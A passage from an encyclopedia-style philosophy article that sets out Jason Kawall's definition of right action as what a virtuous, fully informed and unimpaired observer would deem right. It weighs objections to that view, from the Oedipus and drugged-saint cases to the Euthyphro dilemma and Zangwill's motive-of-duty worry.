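# Jason Kawall's Virtuous Ideal Observers: The Account and Its Objections

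## What is wrong with defining right action by what a virtuous person would do?

A virtuous ideal observer is an imaginary person who has the virtues, knows every fact relevant to the case, and has nothing clouding her judgement. Jason Kawall (2002), in *Virtue Theory and Ideal Observers*, proposed that an action is right if and only if such an observer would deem it right. His proposal combines virtue ethics with ideal observer theory. Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, starts from good character and explains other moral notions through it, whereas deontology starts from moral rules and consequentialism from outcomes. Ideal observer theory holds that the responses of a hypothetical observer, free of ordinary human failings of judgement, make moral judgements true. Kawall turned to the observer because he thought virtue ethicists had defined right action badly, and much of his case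 for his own definition rests on the faults he found in theirs.

### Firth's ideal observer

Harman (1986), in *Moral Agent and Impartial Spectator*, traces the idea of settling moral questions by a well-placed spectator's reactions to Francis Hutcheson, David Hume and Adam Smith in the eighteenth century. The best-known modern version is Roderick Firth's analysis of moral language in his 1952 paper *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*. According to Firth's formula, quoted in Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, to apply a moral word to something is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a specified way under specified conditions.

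*The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* (Campbell, 2018) describes the six traits Firth gave this observer. The observer is omniscient about non-moral facts. *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics* (Taliaferro, 2005) explains that the definition would be circular if the observer already knew all the moral facts. Firth also avoided circularity by requiring the observer to know all the non-moral facts, not just the relevant ones. A fact is relevant if knowing it would change an ideal observer's reaction, so relevance cannot be used to define an ideal observer. The observer is also "omnipercipient": it can picture every actual fact, and the consequences of every possible act, as vividly as if it were perceiving them. Firth thought that people often treat strangers badly because they fail to imagine the strangers' joys and sorrows.

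The next two traits remove bias. The observer is disinterested, or "entirely lacking in particular interests", and dispassionate, or "incapable of experiencing any emotions at all" (Firth, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality*, 2002). It is also consistent, so it does not approve of an act on one occasion and disapprove of the same act on another. In every other respect it is a normal human being, though Firth admitted that any plausible description of it would be "a partial description of God".

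Firth deliberately left the virtues off this list. He considered adding love and compassion but decided that they make someone a better person without necessarily making him a better judge. He thought that whatever they contribute to judging comes from the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with them, which his observer already had. Kawall disagrees, partly because an observer with only Firth's traits could be mildly sadistic.

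### The qualified-agent account

Virtue ethicists also appealed to a judge, but to what she does rather than what she thinks of other people's conduct. In *Virtue Theory and Abortion*, Hursthouse (1991) set out the theory in a few premises so that readers could compare it with its rivals. A utilitarian starts from the premise that an action is right if and only if it promotes the best consequences, and a deontologist from the premise that it is right if and only if it accords with a moral rule. Hursthouse's virtue ethicist says that an action is right if and only if a virtuous agent would do it in the circumstances. A virtuous agent is one who has and exercises the virtues, and a virtue is a character trait that a human being needs in order to flourish or live well. The definition of right action therefore rests on human flourishing and is not immediately circular.

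Hursthouse allowed that two virtuous people might choose differently in the same circumstances. One might take her father off life support and another might keep hers on it, and both could be acting rightly.

Philosophers now call this definition the qualified-agent account. Kawall calls it the "standard virtue theory account of rightness", or SVAR, and cites a survey in which Justin Oakley treats it as essential to any form of virtue ethics. A fault in it would therefore matter to other virtue ethicists as well as Hursthouse.

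Because it uses "if and only if," the account implies both that whatever a virtuous agent would do is right and that nothing else is. Kawall gives counterexamples to both claims.

In Greek legend, Oedipus marries a woman without knowing that she is his mother. Kawall takes the case from Robert Louden, who used it to show that a man can act on the best information he has, from honourable motives and wholly in character, and still do something terrible. If Oedipus is virtuous, he does what a virtuous agent does in his circumstances, so the account makes it right for him to sleep with his mother. Oedipus himself disagrees once he learns the truth. One may doubt that he was a model of virtue, since he had also killed his father in a quarrel on the road, but the objection doesn't depend on his example. Kawall's later survey, *Qualified Agent and Agent-Based Virtue Ethics and the Problems of Right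 Action* (2014), gives a plainer case. A careful and benevolent doctor gives the best available treatment for a mild disease in an isolated village, and a hundred people are permanently harmed because of an allergy she had no reason to suspect.

In those cases the agent is of sound mind but lacks a fact. Kawall next imagines a moral saint on a large dose of a hallucinogen who tries to teach a child to fly by throwing her from a tall building. If a saint would do this while hallucinating, then the qualified-agent account implies that it is right to throw children from tall buildings while hallucinating.

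The addict's case poses the opposite problem. A man who has taken a large dose of a hallucinogen comes upon a burning house with a child inside. Because he is an addict with a very high tolerance, he can still go in and bring the child out. Kawall supposes, "plausibly enough", that no virtuous agent is an addict with such a tolerance, so none could manage the rescue after the same dose. Since no virtuous agent would rescue the child in these circumstances, the account implies that the rescue is not right.

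A defender might answer that the addict's tolerance is part of the circumstances, so a virtuous person with the same tolerance would save the child. This seems a fair reply to the addict case, but it does not help with a case by Robert Johnson that Kawall reports in the 2014 survey. A habitual liar who wants to reform ought to keep a log of her lies and note what tempts her to tell them. No fully virtuous person would keep such a log, since she would have nothing to record. Keeping the log is right because of a defect in the liar's character, and a defender cannot count that defect among the circumstances and still imagine a virtuous person in them.

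### Right action and morally justified action

Kawall thinks Oedipus and the saint acted wrongly even if nobody could blame them, because an action can be morally justified without being right. Suppose you give someone a pill that you have every reason to believe is aspirin, but it is arsenic. Your action was morally justified, because you had good reason to think it right, and you are not to blame, but it was still wrong. An action can also be right without being justified, as may be true when a lunatic puts fluoride in a city's water hoping to poison everyone.

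The drugged saint has a weaker claim to have acted rightly than the person who gave the pill. He might not be concerned with morality at all while drugged, and then he would only be free of blame. Oedipus could be said to have acted rightly in a more subjective sense of "right", because he did his best. Kawall replies that virtuous people do not talk this way about themselves. A virtuous agent who looks back calmly and with fuller information can conclude that what she did was wrong, though she was justified in doing it at the time. If her later verdict counts for anything, her behaviour at the time cannot be the measure of rightness.

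Some virtue ethicists have since used "right" to mean praiseworthy or morally excellent. Daniel Russell and Liezl van Zyl do so in reply to Johnson, arguing that the liar ought to keep her log but that doing so is not excellent enough to count as right. Kawall objects that the doctor in the village is at best blameless, not praiseworthy, for what she did to her patients. Intuitions may be less clear here, since many people would praise her for going. His other objection is harder to answer. Virtuous people act entirely in character when they pay the correct bus fare or brush their teeth, but these actions are not excellent. And if "right" means praiseworthy, virtue ethicists still need to explain which actions are required or permitted, which is what their rivals usually mean by the word.

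### Attempts to repair the account

Hursthouse noted in 1991 that there may be no right action in a situation that a virtuous agent could never have got into. This point does not exclude the drug cases, because even someone who would never choose to take the drug could be given it unknowingly, for example by a dinner companion who slips a hallucinogen into their glass. Kawall finds it hard to think of any situation that bad luck or other people could not force a virtuous person into.

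In her 1999 book *On Virtue Ethics*, Hursthouse added the word "characteristically" to the definition, so that an action is right if and only if a virtuous agent would characteristically (that is, acting in character) do it in the circumstances. The addition makes some sense, because a virtuous person's behavior doesn't always come from her virtues. Her virtues would have nothing to do with how she behaved if she were dropped on the surface of Mercury, and perhaps the same is true if she had taken hallucinogens.

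Kawall asks what would put an action out of character. Strangeness alone is not enough, because your virtues would be fully engaged even if an army commander threatened to kill twenty villagers unless you killed an intelligent unicorn. The absence of a moral decision, as on Mercury, does not explain the case of the drugged saint, who does face one. Impairment is the most promising candidate. For example, a reserved and careful man who is not used to drinking might have several whiskies and end up dancing on a pool table. Kawall is not sure that even this is out of character for the man, but he grants it for the sake of argument.

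The concession does not solve the revised account's problem, because Oedipus was not impaired and acted in character throughout. Hursthouse's full formula also has a clause for tragic dilemmas, in which every option is dreadful, as when a parent must choose one child to live or lose them all. That clause does not cover Oedipus either, since he had better options and lacked only the knowledge to take them.

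Kawall adds a case in which the drug improves the agent. It expands a virtuous woman's mind far beyond ordinary human limits. In a complicated situation, she foresees terrible consequences that an undrugged virtuous person would miss, and she finds a much better course of action. But she is acting out of character, because she lacks these powers without the drug, so the revised account counts the undrugged person's mistaken action as right instead of hers.

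For Michael Slote, an act is admirable when it exhibits or expresses a good motive such as benevolence, not merely because a good person performs it. This avoids the case of the expanded mind, since the woman means well. But the view has trouble with incompetence, because it implies that a virtuous but temporarily confused doctor acts rightly in benevolently and skilfully performing an unnecessary and dangerous operation. It also has trouble with bad people. In an example of Daniel Doviak's, which Kawall takes up in 2014, a cruel man refrains from hurting an innocent person only because he is afraid of being caught. His motive is bad whichever way he acts, so Slote cannot call even his restraint permissible.

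A last repair limits the definition to normal conditions. It copies a familiar theory of colour, described by Harman, on which an object is red if it would look red to normal observers in good light. Kawall replies that lacking a relevant fact is a normal condition, so this version still counts wrongs done in ignorance as right. For abnormal conditions, one would need another definition or would have to say that no action is right, which leaves large gaps. The comparison with colour also fails. When a red object looks orange in yellow light, the theory of colour still counts it as red, because it would look red to someone in good light. The qualified-agent account cannot correct for circumstances in this way, because its virtuous agent has to act in the same circumstances that make the case hard.

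Together, the addict and the saint pose a dilemma for anyone who appeals to character, motive or normal conditions. If a virtuous person's virtues can still operate under a heavy dose of hallucinogens, and that state counts as normal, then the saint who means well but throws the child from the building to its death acts rightly. If the virtues cannot operate, or the state is abnormal, then no virtuous agent is left to set the standard in the addict's circumstances. Even if a virtuous person in that state rescued the child from the burning house, she would be acting out of character, so her doing it could not make the addict's rescue right. Slote may be able to explain why the addict's rescue is right, because his later work judges an act by the agent's own overall motivation, and an addict can be kind. But the well-meaning saint is still a counterexample, and one is enough to refute the definition.

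### Justified belief

Linda Zagzebski applied the same pattern to the theory of knowledge in her 1996 book *Virtues of the Mind*. She defined a justified belief as one that a person with intellectually virtuous motives (who is careful, say, and wants the truth) might hold in similar circumstances if she understood her cognitive situation as a virtuous person would. Zagzebski described this as exactly parallel to the definition of a right act.

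Kawall thinks the first mistake is the parallel between right action and justified belief. An intellectually virtuous woman drinking tea hears a respected meteorologist forecast snow on the radio, and believes it. A man in the same circumstances believes it will snow because of the pattern of the tea leaves in his cup. A virtuous person might believe the same thing in those circumstances, so defining justified belief by what a virtuous person might believe makes his belief justified, which it plainly is not. A person can do the right thing by luck or for a bad reason, but can't be justified that way. Right action is therefore more like true belief, which a person can also reach by luck, while justified belief corresponds to morally justified action.

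The tea leaves case can be handled by adding a clause that requires the believer to form the belief the way a virtuous person would. Hallucination is a more serious problem. A virtuous believer who has taken a large dose of a hallucinogen tries hard to be careful but still ends up convinced that the walls are bending and that her shower curtain is full of moving faces. Under Zagzebski's definition, these beliefs are justified.

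Some philosophers would accept that result, because they judge a belief by how things seem from the inside. Kawall offers another case in reply to them. A woman with a head injury tries to reason by *modus ponens* (from "if P then Q" and "P", infer "Q"), a rule she has long accepted, but in her confusion she mixes up the two parts of the conditional. Her conclusions fail by her own standards. Yet her motives are good, and she understands her situation as well as a virtuous person with that injury would, so her conclusions also count as justified.

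Kawall traces all these failures to two sources. Virtuous people can lack crucial information through no fault of their own, as Oedipus did. A situation can also impair the people in it, so that what they do or believe there is a poor guide even to their own best judgement. He therefore keeps the virtuous person as the standard but uses her judgement instead of her behaviour, and has her judge with full information from outside the situation.

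## How does Kawall define right action through virtuous observers?

Kawall defines an action as right for an agent in particular circumstances if and only if an observer who is virtuous, fully informed and unimpaired would deem it right. He calls this the "ideal observer account of rightness", or IOAR. Under a companion definition, the IOAJ, a belief is justified for someone in a particular situation if and only if a fully informed and unimpaired observer with the intellectual virtues would deem it justified.

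The observer can judge people who have taken the drug without taking it herself. She can see that the hallucinating saint is about to kill a child and that the addict is saving one, so she deems the first action wrong and the second right, even if she could never have managed the rescue herself.

Being outside the situation also helps the observer assess beliefs. Kawall points out that she can assess the beliefs of someone undergoing brainwashing without being brainwashed herself. He also imagines a woman whose head injury convinces her that the gambler's fallacy (expecting red because black has come up several times) is a good way to reason in her situation. The woman applies it carefully, but the observer knows that the method is unreliable and deems the resulting beliefs unjustified. Full information need not make the observer too strict, because she is assessing whether a belief is justified,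 not whether it is true. She could deem Oedipus justified in believing that his wife was unrelated to him and still deem the marriage wrong.

### Full information

A fully informed observer has true beliefs about every proposition relevant to the case and no false ones. Kawall requires true belief instead of justified belief because the IOAJ would otherwise define justified belief in terms of itself.

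Kawall adapts his test of relevance from Thomas Carson's 1984 book *The Status of Morality*. A proposition is relevant to a judgement about something if believing it would make a difference to an ideal observer's reaction. It is also relevant if it belongs to a group of propositions that would together make a difference, and no smaller part of the group would have exactly the same effect. The second condition covers facts that matter only in combination. Learning only that a pill contains penicillin, or only that the patient is allergic to penicillin, may not change anyone's view of the nurse who hands it over, but learning both will. The requirement about smaller parts stops irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the nurse's shoes, from counting as relevant just because they are added to the group.

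The test defines relevance by an ideal observer's reactions, but an ideal observer is defined partly as someone with true beliefs about everything relevant. This looks like the circle that Firth avoided by making his observer omniscient about non-moral facts. Kawall does not discuss the problem.

The problem can be avoided by defining "fully informed" without mentioning relevance or an ideal observer. A virtuous and unimpaired observer with some stock of true beliefs is fully informed about an action when no further truths, added singly or together, would change her judgement of it. This condition also yields a single verdict. If two different stocks of truths would each make her fully informed, adding the truths in one to the other would not change her judgement. Her judgement on the combined stock must therefore match her judgement on each, so the two agree. The repair works, but by the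 same reasoning it makes Kawall's observer judge exactly as she would if she were omniscient.

The repair must also restrict the truths to non-moral ones, as Firth did but Kawall's wording does not. Believing that an action is wrong would affect an observer's reaction to it, so without this restriction the action's wrongness counts as a relevant fact. The observer would then need to know whether the action is wrong before she could judge whether it is.

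### Impairment

Kawall uses "unimpaired" broadly. The observer has enough time to think the case through, and she is free of distractions, drugs, coercion and any personal interest in the people involved. If she knew that ten thousand people would die unless she condemned a certain action, her verdict might reflect the threat rather than the action. Kawall admits in a footnote that this description is imprecise, and he relies on intuition where it is unclear.

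The imprecision could cause trouble. Kawall cannot exclude every drug, because the one that expands a virtuous woman's mind makes her a better judge. He has to exclude only the influences that make judgement worse, and this seems to presuppose a standard of good moral judgement before the IOAR has supplied one. The worry is slight for drink, exhaustion and haste, since these also impair people's judgement about arithmetic and road signs. It is more serious for personal interests, which may distort a judgement or may enable someone to see the case properly.

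### Can an outsider understand a particular life?

Many virtue ethicists would press that last point. They say their theory deals with real people in particular situations, whose friendships, feelings and commitments no general rule can capture. Someone in the middle of a situation may understand it vividly, an advantage that an outside observer seems to lack.

Kawall replies that the observer knows all these particulars, including how the people are related and how deep their commitments are. She also knows what a person's pain will feel like, not just that the person will be in pain. She may well know more than anyone in the situation, as she would in Oedipus's case. His later paper *Virtue Theory, Ideal Observers, and the Supererogatory* adds that the observers judge an action relative to the agent's own roles, obligations and capacities.

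The other half of his reply is about emotion. Firth did not require his observer to have the virtues, but Kawall does, and virtues include concerns and feelings. He quotes Lawrence Blum, who describes compassion as involving "imaginative dwelling on the condition of the other person" as well as an active regard for that person's good. An observer with this virtue will not dismiss a friendship as irrelevant. Kawall also denies that he is proposing a radical change. In ordinary circumstances a virtuous person is clear-headed and knows enough, so her actions reflect her best judgement, and we can find the right action by asking what she would do. The two standards give different results only when she is impaired or ill-informed, and then few people would want to follow her.

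This is a good answer to the charge that the observer is cold, but a less complete answer about vividness. Kawall defines full information as a set of true beliefs, and believing that a pain is terrible is not obviously the same as grasping what it is like. Firth gave his observer a separate power of imagination for this purpose. Kawall needs something similar, which would have to come from either a broader notion of information or virtues such as compassion.

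### What makes a trait a virtue?

The IOAR gives little guidance about which actions are right without an account of the virtues. Kawall grounds rightness in the judgements of observers who already have the virtues, and he leaves open what makes a trait a virtue. Some summaries of the 2002 paper wrongly have him grounding the virtues in the responses of ideal observers. He made the structure explicit in *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty* (2004), which describes a "mixed" theory. Rightness in this theory is response-dependent, meaning that an action is right because certain people would respond to it in a certain way, but the virtues need an independent account. If a virtue were simply whatever virtuous observers approved of, there would be no way to pick out the observers.

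In the 2002 paper, Kawall borrows Hursthouse's account of the virtues as the traits humans need in order to flourish, which keeps his definition from being circular. This raises the question of whether such an unusual observer could have human virtues. Kawall replies by analogy that sensitive hearing may be essential for a cat to flourish, but other animals can have it too. Similarly, the observer can have the traits that humans need, whether or not she needs them herself. Kawall uses Hursthouse's account only for exposition. He says in a footnote that attempts to ground the virtues in human flourishing are "ultimately untenable", and in the main text that a virtue theorist must eventually answer the question of what grounds them.

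Kawall had already offered an answer in his dissertation, *Virtues, Ideal Observers, and the Foundations of Normativity* (2001), which may be the source of the common summary. He started with the traits that psychologically healthy human beings consider ideal, and called people with those traits "semi-ideal observers". Ideal observers are those who have the traits that semi-ideal observers consider ideal. Kawall thought that theories of human nature owe much of their appeal to our ideals, so he appealed to the ideals directly. He argued that because our ideals reflect human needs and ways of life, we have reason to care what observers with these traits would say.

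The second step presumably allows for correction, since people of better character may see faults in the ideals that produced them, but it does not guarantee it. If psychologically healthy people in a warlike society idealise ruthlessness, the semi-ideal observers will be ruthless, and they may well choose ruthless successors. Kawall could reply that people who admire ruthlessness are not healthy. But if "healthy" already means "morally decent", the derivation is circular.

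William Frankena raised a more general objection in his textbook *Ethics*. He argued that we can only conceive of character traits as including tendencies to act in certain ways. Being just, for instance, involves tending to act justly, which means conforming to a principle of justice. He also found it hard to see how we could know which traits to encourage unless we already accepted principles such as utility or justice. If he is right, an account like Kawall's is circular, because it explains right action through the virtuous observer and the observer through her virtues, which must in turn be explained through right action.

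Kawall (2009), in *In Defense of the Primacy of the Virtues*, answers the part about tendencies fairly convincingly. Being in love is more than a tendency to do things, such as sending flowers, that count as loving on independent grounds. Sending flowers is loving when it comes from love, but cruel when the sender hopes to set off the recipient's allergies. Similarly, honest acts may be those that come from a love of truth and respect for other people. We usually recognise honest people by what they do, but this proves little, since doctors recognise diseases by their symptoms and still explain the symptoms by the disease.

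Kawall still has to explain which traits to encourage. Malice, like benevolence, is a rich inner state that explains what people do, so something else must make benevolence a virtue and malice a vice. He concedes that most existing accounts based on human nature would not help, because they build moral ideas into human nature from the start. He thinks it more promising to treat the virtues as, roughly, the traits we would come to value in the members of a society if we had full information, including about the traits' probable effects. He does not work this out, and admits that it leaves "a rather large promissory note".

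The suggestion avoids Frankena's circle if "value" here describes a psychological fact about us rather than a correct judgement about what is good. But the list of virtues then depends on who "we" are, and a warrior and a monk may value different traits even with full information.

Kawall could explain the virtues by what is good for human beings, as Hursthouse does. This would not be circular, because the IOAR defines only right action. He resists this option in 2009 because he is defending a more radical virtue ethics, in which both goodness and rightness depend on the virtues. Someone who wanted only the IOAR could explain the virtues this way, though goodness would then be more basic than the observer's judgement.

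### The chronic liar

Robert Johnson published his case of the chronic liar in 2003, a year after Kawall's paper, so it is a fair test of Kawall's definition, which was not designed to handle it. The liar keeps a log of her lies and pauses before she speaks to consider why she is tempted to lie and who would be hurt. No fully virtuous person needs to do this. The opposite problem arises for a bad-tempered squash player who has just lost a match. A virtuous loser would shake the winner's hand, but this player would probably punch the winner if he tried, so he should smile and leave.

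The IOAR gives the right answer in both cases. The observer knows about the liar's habit and the player's temper, and she can approve of what they do without being in their position. Asking what a virtuous person would advise also works here, but it fails with people who react badly to advice. If a man reliably does the opposite of what he is told, a kind adviser might recommend the wrong action to get him to do the right one. Her judgement of what he should do is then a better guide to rightness than her advice.

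Valerie Tiberius proposed a different repair, which Kawall discusses in his 2014 survey. On her account, an action is right if and only if it accords with the reasons that would guide a completely virtuous person in the circumstances. Even a virtuous person cares about improving herself, so the liar's log accords with a reason that would guide her. Svensson objected that a fully virtuous person would have reason to maintain her character, not to improve it, and that on this account the reasons, not the virtues, make the action right. Kawall suggests that Tiberius could answer the first objection by saying that the liar acts on reasons of honesty, in her own way. Kawall himself objects that virtuous people can be misled about which reasons apply. A virtuous person with excellent but misleading evidence that a harmless traveller is a wanted murderer may tackle him out of civic duty, but an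 observer who knew the truth would not deem this right.

Van Zyl (2011), in *What About Ought?*, adds a case in which someone who knows the facts would still go wrong by acting on a virtuous person's reasons. A man has made two women pregnant after promising to marry each of them, and one of them no longer wants him. A virtuous person's reasons, such as keeping promises and taking responsibility, seem to support marrying the other. But he is hopelessly addicted to drugs, and van Zyl thinks he should marry nobody until he overcomes the addiction. She suggests that flawed people will sometimes do better by avoiding what a vicious person would characteristically do.

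This fits Van Zyl's wider strategy of separating the assessment of actions from guidance about what to do. In *Right action and the non-virtuous agent* (2010), she keeps Hursthouse's criterion for assessing actions and uses rules such as "be honest" and "don't be cruel" for guidance.

Kawall (2021), in *Virtue Ethics, Narrative, and Revisionary Accounts of Rightness*, argues that using "right" to mean morally excellent changes the subject. He notes that excellence comes in degrees, while permissibility usually does not. He also argues that the criterion fails as a measure of excellence. In his example, Henri, a member of a gang of petty criminals, ends up guarding a kidnapped family whom the gang plans to kill. He helps them escape, risking his life and a long prison sentence. Because no virtuous person would have been a trusted member of the gang, his action cannot count as right under the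 criterion, although a virtuous person's refusal to take too large a slice of cake can.

Kawall accepts that an agent's past can matter. A man who gets drunk while he is supposed to be watching children in a pool, and wakes just in time to pull one out, is not a hero. Kawall suggests that the relevant factors are how far the agent created the situation and how serious the earlier fault was compared with what followed. The 2021 chapter does not argue for the IOAR, but a fully informed observer seems well placed to weigh both factors.

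By then Kawall had already replaced his single definition with several. In his 2014 version, an action is permissible if at least one virtuous, fully informed and unimpaired observer would deem it permissible, and required if all such observers would deem it required. It is praiseworthy to the extent that such observers would deem it praiseworthy. The original definition, with its single observer, did not make these distinctions, which matter in cases like that of a doctor who volunteers to work in a plague-stricken city. Observers can admire her without thinking that every doctor who stays home acts wrongly. They can also approve of brushing one's teeth without admiring it.

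Svensson doubted that approval could distinguish required, permissible and heroic actions, since a virtuous observer approves of all three. Kawall answers that approvals differ in their objects, strength, feel and content. For example, one can approve of a piece of music for a party but not for a memorial service. Svensson also asked whether a virtuous observer would have any attitude towards which shoe someone ties first. Kawall replies that the observer could mildly agree to either choice.

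The reply about the shoes seems sufficient, because an observer can deem something permissible without enthusiasm. The other reply is weaker, because differences in strength and feel do not show which approvals mark an action as required. An approval whose content is "this is required" already uses the idea the definition is supposed to explain.

Van Zyl has since questioned the search for a definition of right action. *Virtuous and right action* (2020) sets out her "relaxed" view that rightness is not a particular quality shared by all right actions. She thinks virtue ethics does better with a richer vocabulary of virtuous and vicious action. Someone who agrees with her has little reason to look for a formula like the IOAR, but must still decide whether the liar ought to keep her log.

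## Does an ideal observer's approval make an action right?

In his 1971 book *Our Knowledge of Right and Wrong*, Jonathan Harrison raised what Kawall calls a standard objection to ideal observer theories. Suppose we had all the facts right about some kind of action, but discovered that an ideal observer would react to it wholly differently from us. Harrison thought that before changing our minds, we would want someone to show us that the observer "was right to feel approval of the action in question". If it makes sense to ask whether the approval was right, the approval does not seem to be what makes the action right.

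Kawall accepts this as an objection to Firth. Firth's observer is omniscient and impartial but otherwise a normal human being, and some malice and dishonesty are normal in human beings. The observer could therefore be mildly sadistic, in which case we should not defer to it about cruelty. Impartiality would not rule this out, because the observer might prefer that everyone suffer a little, equally.

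Kawall thinks a virtuous observer escapes the objection. If she disagrees with us, we have reason to accept her judgement even when we have made no factual mistake, because she is benevolent, compassionate and unbiased, and we often are not. Anyone who values the virtues should also value a virtuous person's judgements.

This is a good reason to trust her verdict, but trusting it is different from thinking that it makes an action right. We trust a careful accountant about the total without supposing that the total is correct because she announced it. The IOAR also risks assuming what it should explain. If benevolence is a virtue because other people's welfare matters regardless of the observer's approval, then making her benevolent builds that value into the theory. Hursthouse's appeal to human flourishing, which Kawall borrows, avoids this circularity but leaves a version of Harrison's question.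 Although a trait may help the person who has it to live well, one can still ask why that person's approval should settle what is right for everybody else.

### How the observers judge

Kawall considers three ways the observer might judge, each a problem for his theory. She might ask what a virtuous ideal observer would deem right, but she is one herself, so the advice amounts to "judge as you would judge". She might have nothing to consult, and so no guidance. Or she might apply moral rules or add up consequences, but then the rules or consequences determine what is right and the virtues play no role. Hursthouse's virtuous agent faces the same trilemma when she decides what to do.

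Kawall replies that the virtues involve their own concerns. An honest person cares about the truth, and a grateful person cares about her benefactors. Following Gary Watson, he says that a benevolent person wants others to fare well for their own sake, and that a virtue ethicist need not add that this concern is virtuous because welfare is independently valuable. *Virtue Theory and Ideal Observers* therefore has the observer attend to the people involved, not to a theory. *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty* uses Hallvard Lillehammer's example in which someone can choose a joke over an insult because the joke gives pleasure, without first detecting a further fact that pleasure is a reason for choosing it.

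The reply depends on distinguishing a standard, which specifies what makes an action right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for working out what to do. The IOAR is only a standard. Kawall argues that virtuous observers judge well without consulting it, just as people with good eyes see well without consulting a sophisticated psychological theory of vision. This answers the first two parts of the trilemma, and it answers the third if the observer's concerns are basic, which Kawall's critics deny.

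He adds that an observer who deems an action right does not mean that it satisfies the IOAR, since that would make the account circular again. She might instead simply believe that the action is right, as people believed there was water in a cup before anyone knew the chemistry of water. But according to the IOAR, her belief would be true because she held it, so she would have nothing to find out while making up her mind.

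Kawall avoids this problem in 2004, when he repeats his definition and explains that deeming an action right is "a certain form of approval". An approval need not describe the action as having some property, so the observer can approve without already knowing what rightness is. Kawall still has to distinguish this approval from other kinds without relying on the idea of rightness, and his attempt to separate required actions from permissible ones had the same difficulty.

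### The Euthyphro dilemma

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Philosophers usually put this question to people who think that God's commands make actions right, but Julia Driver, in a passage that Kawall quotes in 2009, puts it to virtue ethicists. She asks why a virtuous agent would advise me to do something. If the agent's advice makes the action right whatever her reasons, the account is "quite capricious". If she has independent reasons, those reasons seem to make the action right, and her advice is "superfluous".

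Copp and Sobel (2004), in *Morality and Virtue*, use an ordinary case to argue that a virtuous person's approval does not make an action right. Someone is drowning, and you can save her at no risk and with almost no effort. You ought to save her because otherwise her life will be wasted. A virtuous person would want you to save her for the same reason, so the virtuous person's approval adds nothing to why you ought to do it. Copp and Sobel say that we admire virtue as a telescope that detects what matters, not as a searchlight that gives moral features to a world that would otherwise have none.

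They agree with Kawall that, roughly, an action is right if and only if a fully informed virtuous person, thinking in character, would want the agent to do it. They deny only that this person's attitude makes the action right. The IOAR's "if and only if" could therefore be true even if the observer merely recognises rightness, and the cases of Oedipus and the addict cannot show whether the observer's attitude explains the action's rightness or the rightness explains the attitude.

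Kawall answers in 2009 by separating three senses of the question "Why is this action wrong?", using torturing puppies as his example. The metaethical question is what an action's wrongness consists in. The normative question is what general standard the action violates. The instantiation question is what about this particular action makes it violate the standard. He first applies the distinction to an imaginary believer who thinks that God's commands determine right and wrong and that God commands everyone to maximise utility. He then gives a virtue ethicist's answers.

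| Why is it wrong to torture puppies? | The believer's answer | The virtue ethicist's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Metaethical sense | It is contrary to God's commands. | Virtuous agents would not do it, or would disapprove of it. |
| Normative sense | It does not maximise utility. | Virtuous agents, given their psychology, would not do it or approve of it, and their approvals follow no simple code. |
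| Instantiation sense | It causes the puppies terrible suffering. | It causes the puppies terrible suffering. |

If virtuous agents turned out to endorse utilitarianism, the virtue ethicist's normative answer would change but her metaethical answer would not. Either way, she can agree with everyone else that torturing puppies is wrong because they suffer. Kawall thinks Copp and Sobel have confused the different senses in which something can make an action right. It doesn't refute utilitarianism to say that torture is wrong because of the suffering and not because it fails to maximise happiness, since a utilitarian cares about happiness partly because she cares about suffering. Similarly, saving the drowning woman is right in the instantiation sense because her death would waste a life, and that is what virtuous people respond to.

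The distinction shows that the drowning case does not by itself refute Kawall, but it does not show that his metaethical answer is correct. Copp and Sobel can accept all three questions and answer the first by saying that the threat to a life makes the rescue right whether or not anyone would approve. One might try to decide between the two views by imagining virtuous people who do not mind if strangers drown, but Kawall can reply that such people would lack benevolence and so would not be virtuous. He then needs a reason for counting benevolence as a virtue that does not come from virtuous people's approval, and Driver's question applies to that reason too.

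Another objection is that most people see at once that torturing puppies is wrong, without thinking about virtuous people. Jonathan Dancy argued that we should take such experience at face value unless we have reason not to, which suggests that the wrongness is there before anyone responds to it. Kawall replies that people raised in a Western society see the Union Jack at once as a British flag because they have learned to, and nobody thinks the pattern itself has a quality of Britishness. Ordinary people likewise have some compassion and some sense of justice, he argues, partly from training and partly from evolved sympathy, so cruelty seems obviously wrong to them.

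The flag example shows that an immediate reaction need not detect an independent property. But although the British could agree to adopt a different flag, they could not make it right to torture puppies by training everyone to enjoy it. Kawall does not have to say that they could, because people trained that way would have lost their compassion, and he thinks a common human reaction has moral authority only if virtuous people share it.

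### Colour and reflective equilibrium

Kawall still has to show that the observers' approvals would not be capricious. He compares them to colour judgements, although he had rejected that comparison as a defence of the qualified-agent account. Light near 660 nanometres looks red to people, and light near 570 looks yellow. The ranges that look red and blue differ greatly in width, so without human eyes there would be little reason to divide the spectrum where we do. Yet people's colour judgements are not arbitrary, because their eyes respond in regular ways and they cannot choose to see red as yellow. Virtuous people's responses to pain could be regular in the same way. One could perhaps write a complicated rule that matched their approvals, but they would not be following the rule, which would only summarise their reactions.

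Kawall admits that the comparison with colour is imperfect, because people do not usually reason their way to a colour, whereas virtuous people often have to weigh one concern against another. An honest and kind person may have to decide whether to tell a painful truth. Kawall suggests that she seeks a reflective equilibrium, adjusting her general rules of thumb and her reactions to particular cases until they fit together. A person's dispositions shape the result, so Albert Schweitzer, the doctor and humanitarian, would reach a very different equilibrium from someone like Hitler. A virtuous person's sense of justice also makes her want to be consistent.

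Kawall's reply works if "arbitrary" means irregular. A virtuous person's judgements would form a stable pattern, and she would not approve of murder on a whim. But "arbitrary" can also mean that there is no good reason to prefer one pattern to another, and consistency does not provide such a reason. A cruel man might make his rules and reactions perfectly consistent. Kawall's contrast between Schweitzer and Hitler illustrates this, because they differ in the character each began with. The reason for preferring Schweitzer's equilibrium has to come from the account of the virtues, which Kawall had not yet given.

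### Duty and the desire for approval

Nick Zangwill objected in 2001 that theories like Kawall's ruin the motive of duty, the desire to do what is right because it is right. If rightness consists in certain people's approval, then someone who knows this and wants to do right wants their approval. Wanting their approval seems shallow, even if they are sensitive and well informed. Zangwill thought the objection would still apply if most people had never heard of the theory, because their moral motivation should be able to survive learning what rightness is.

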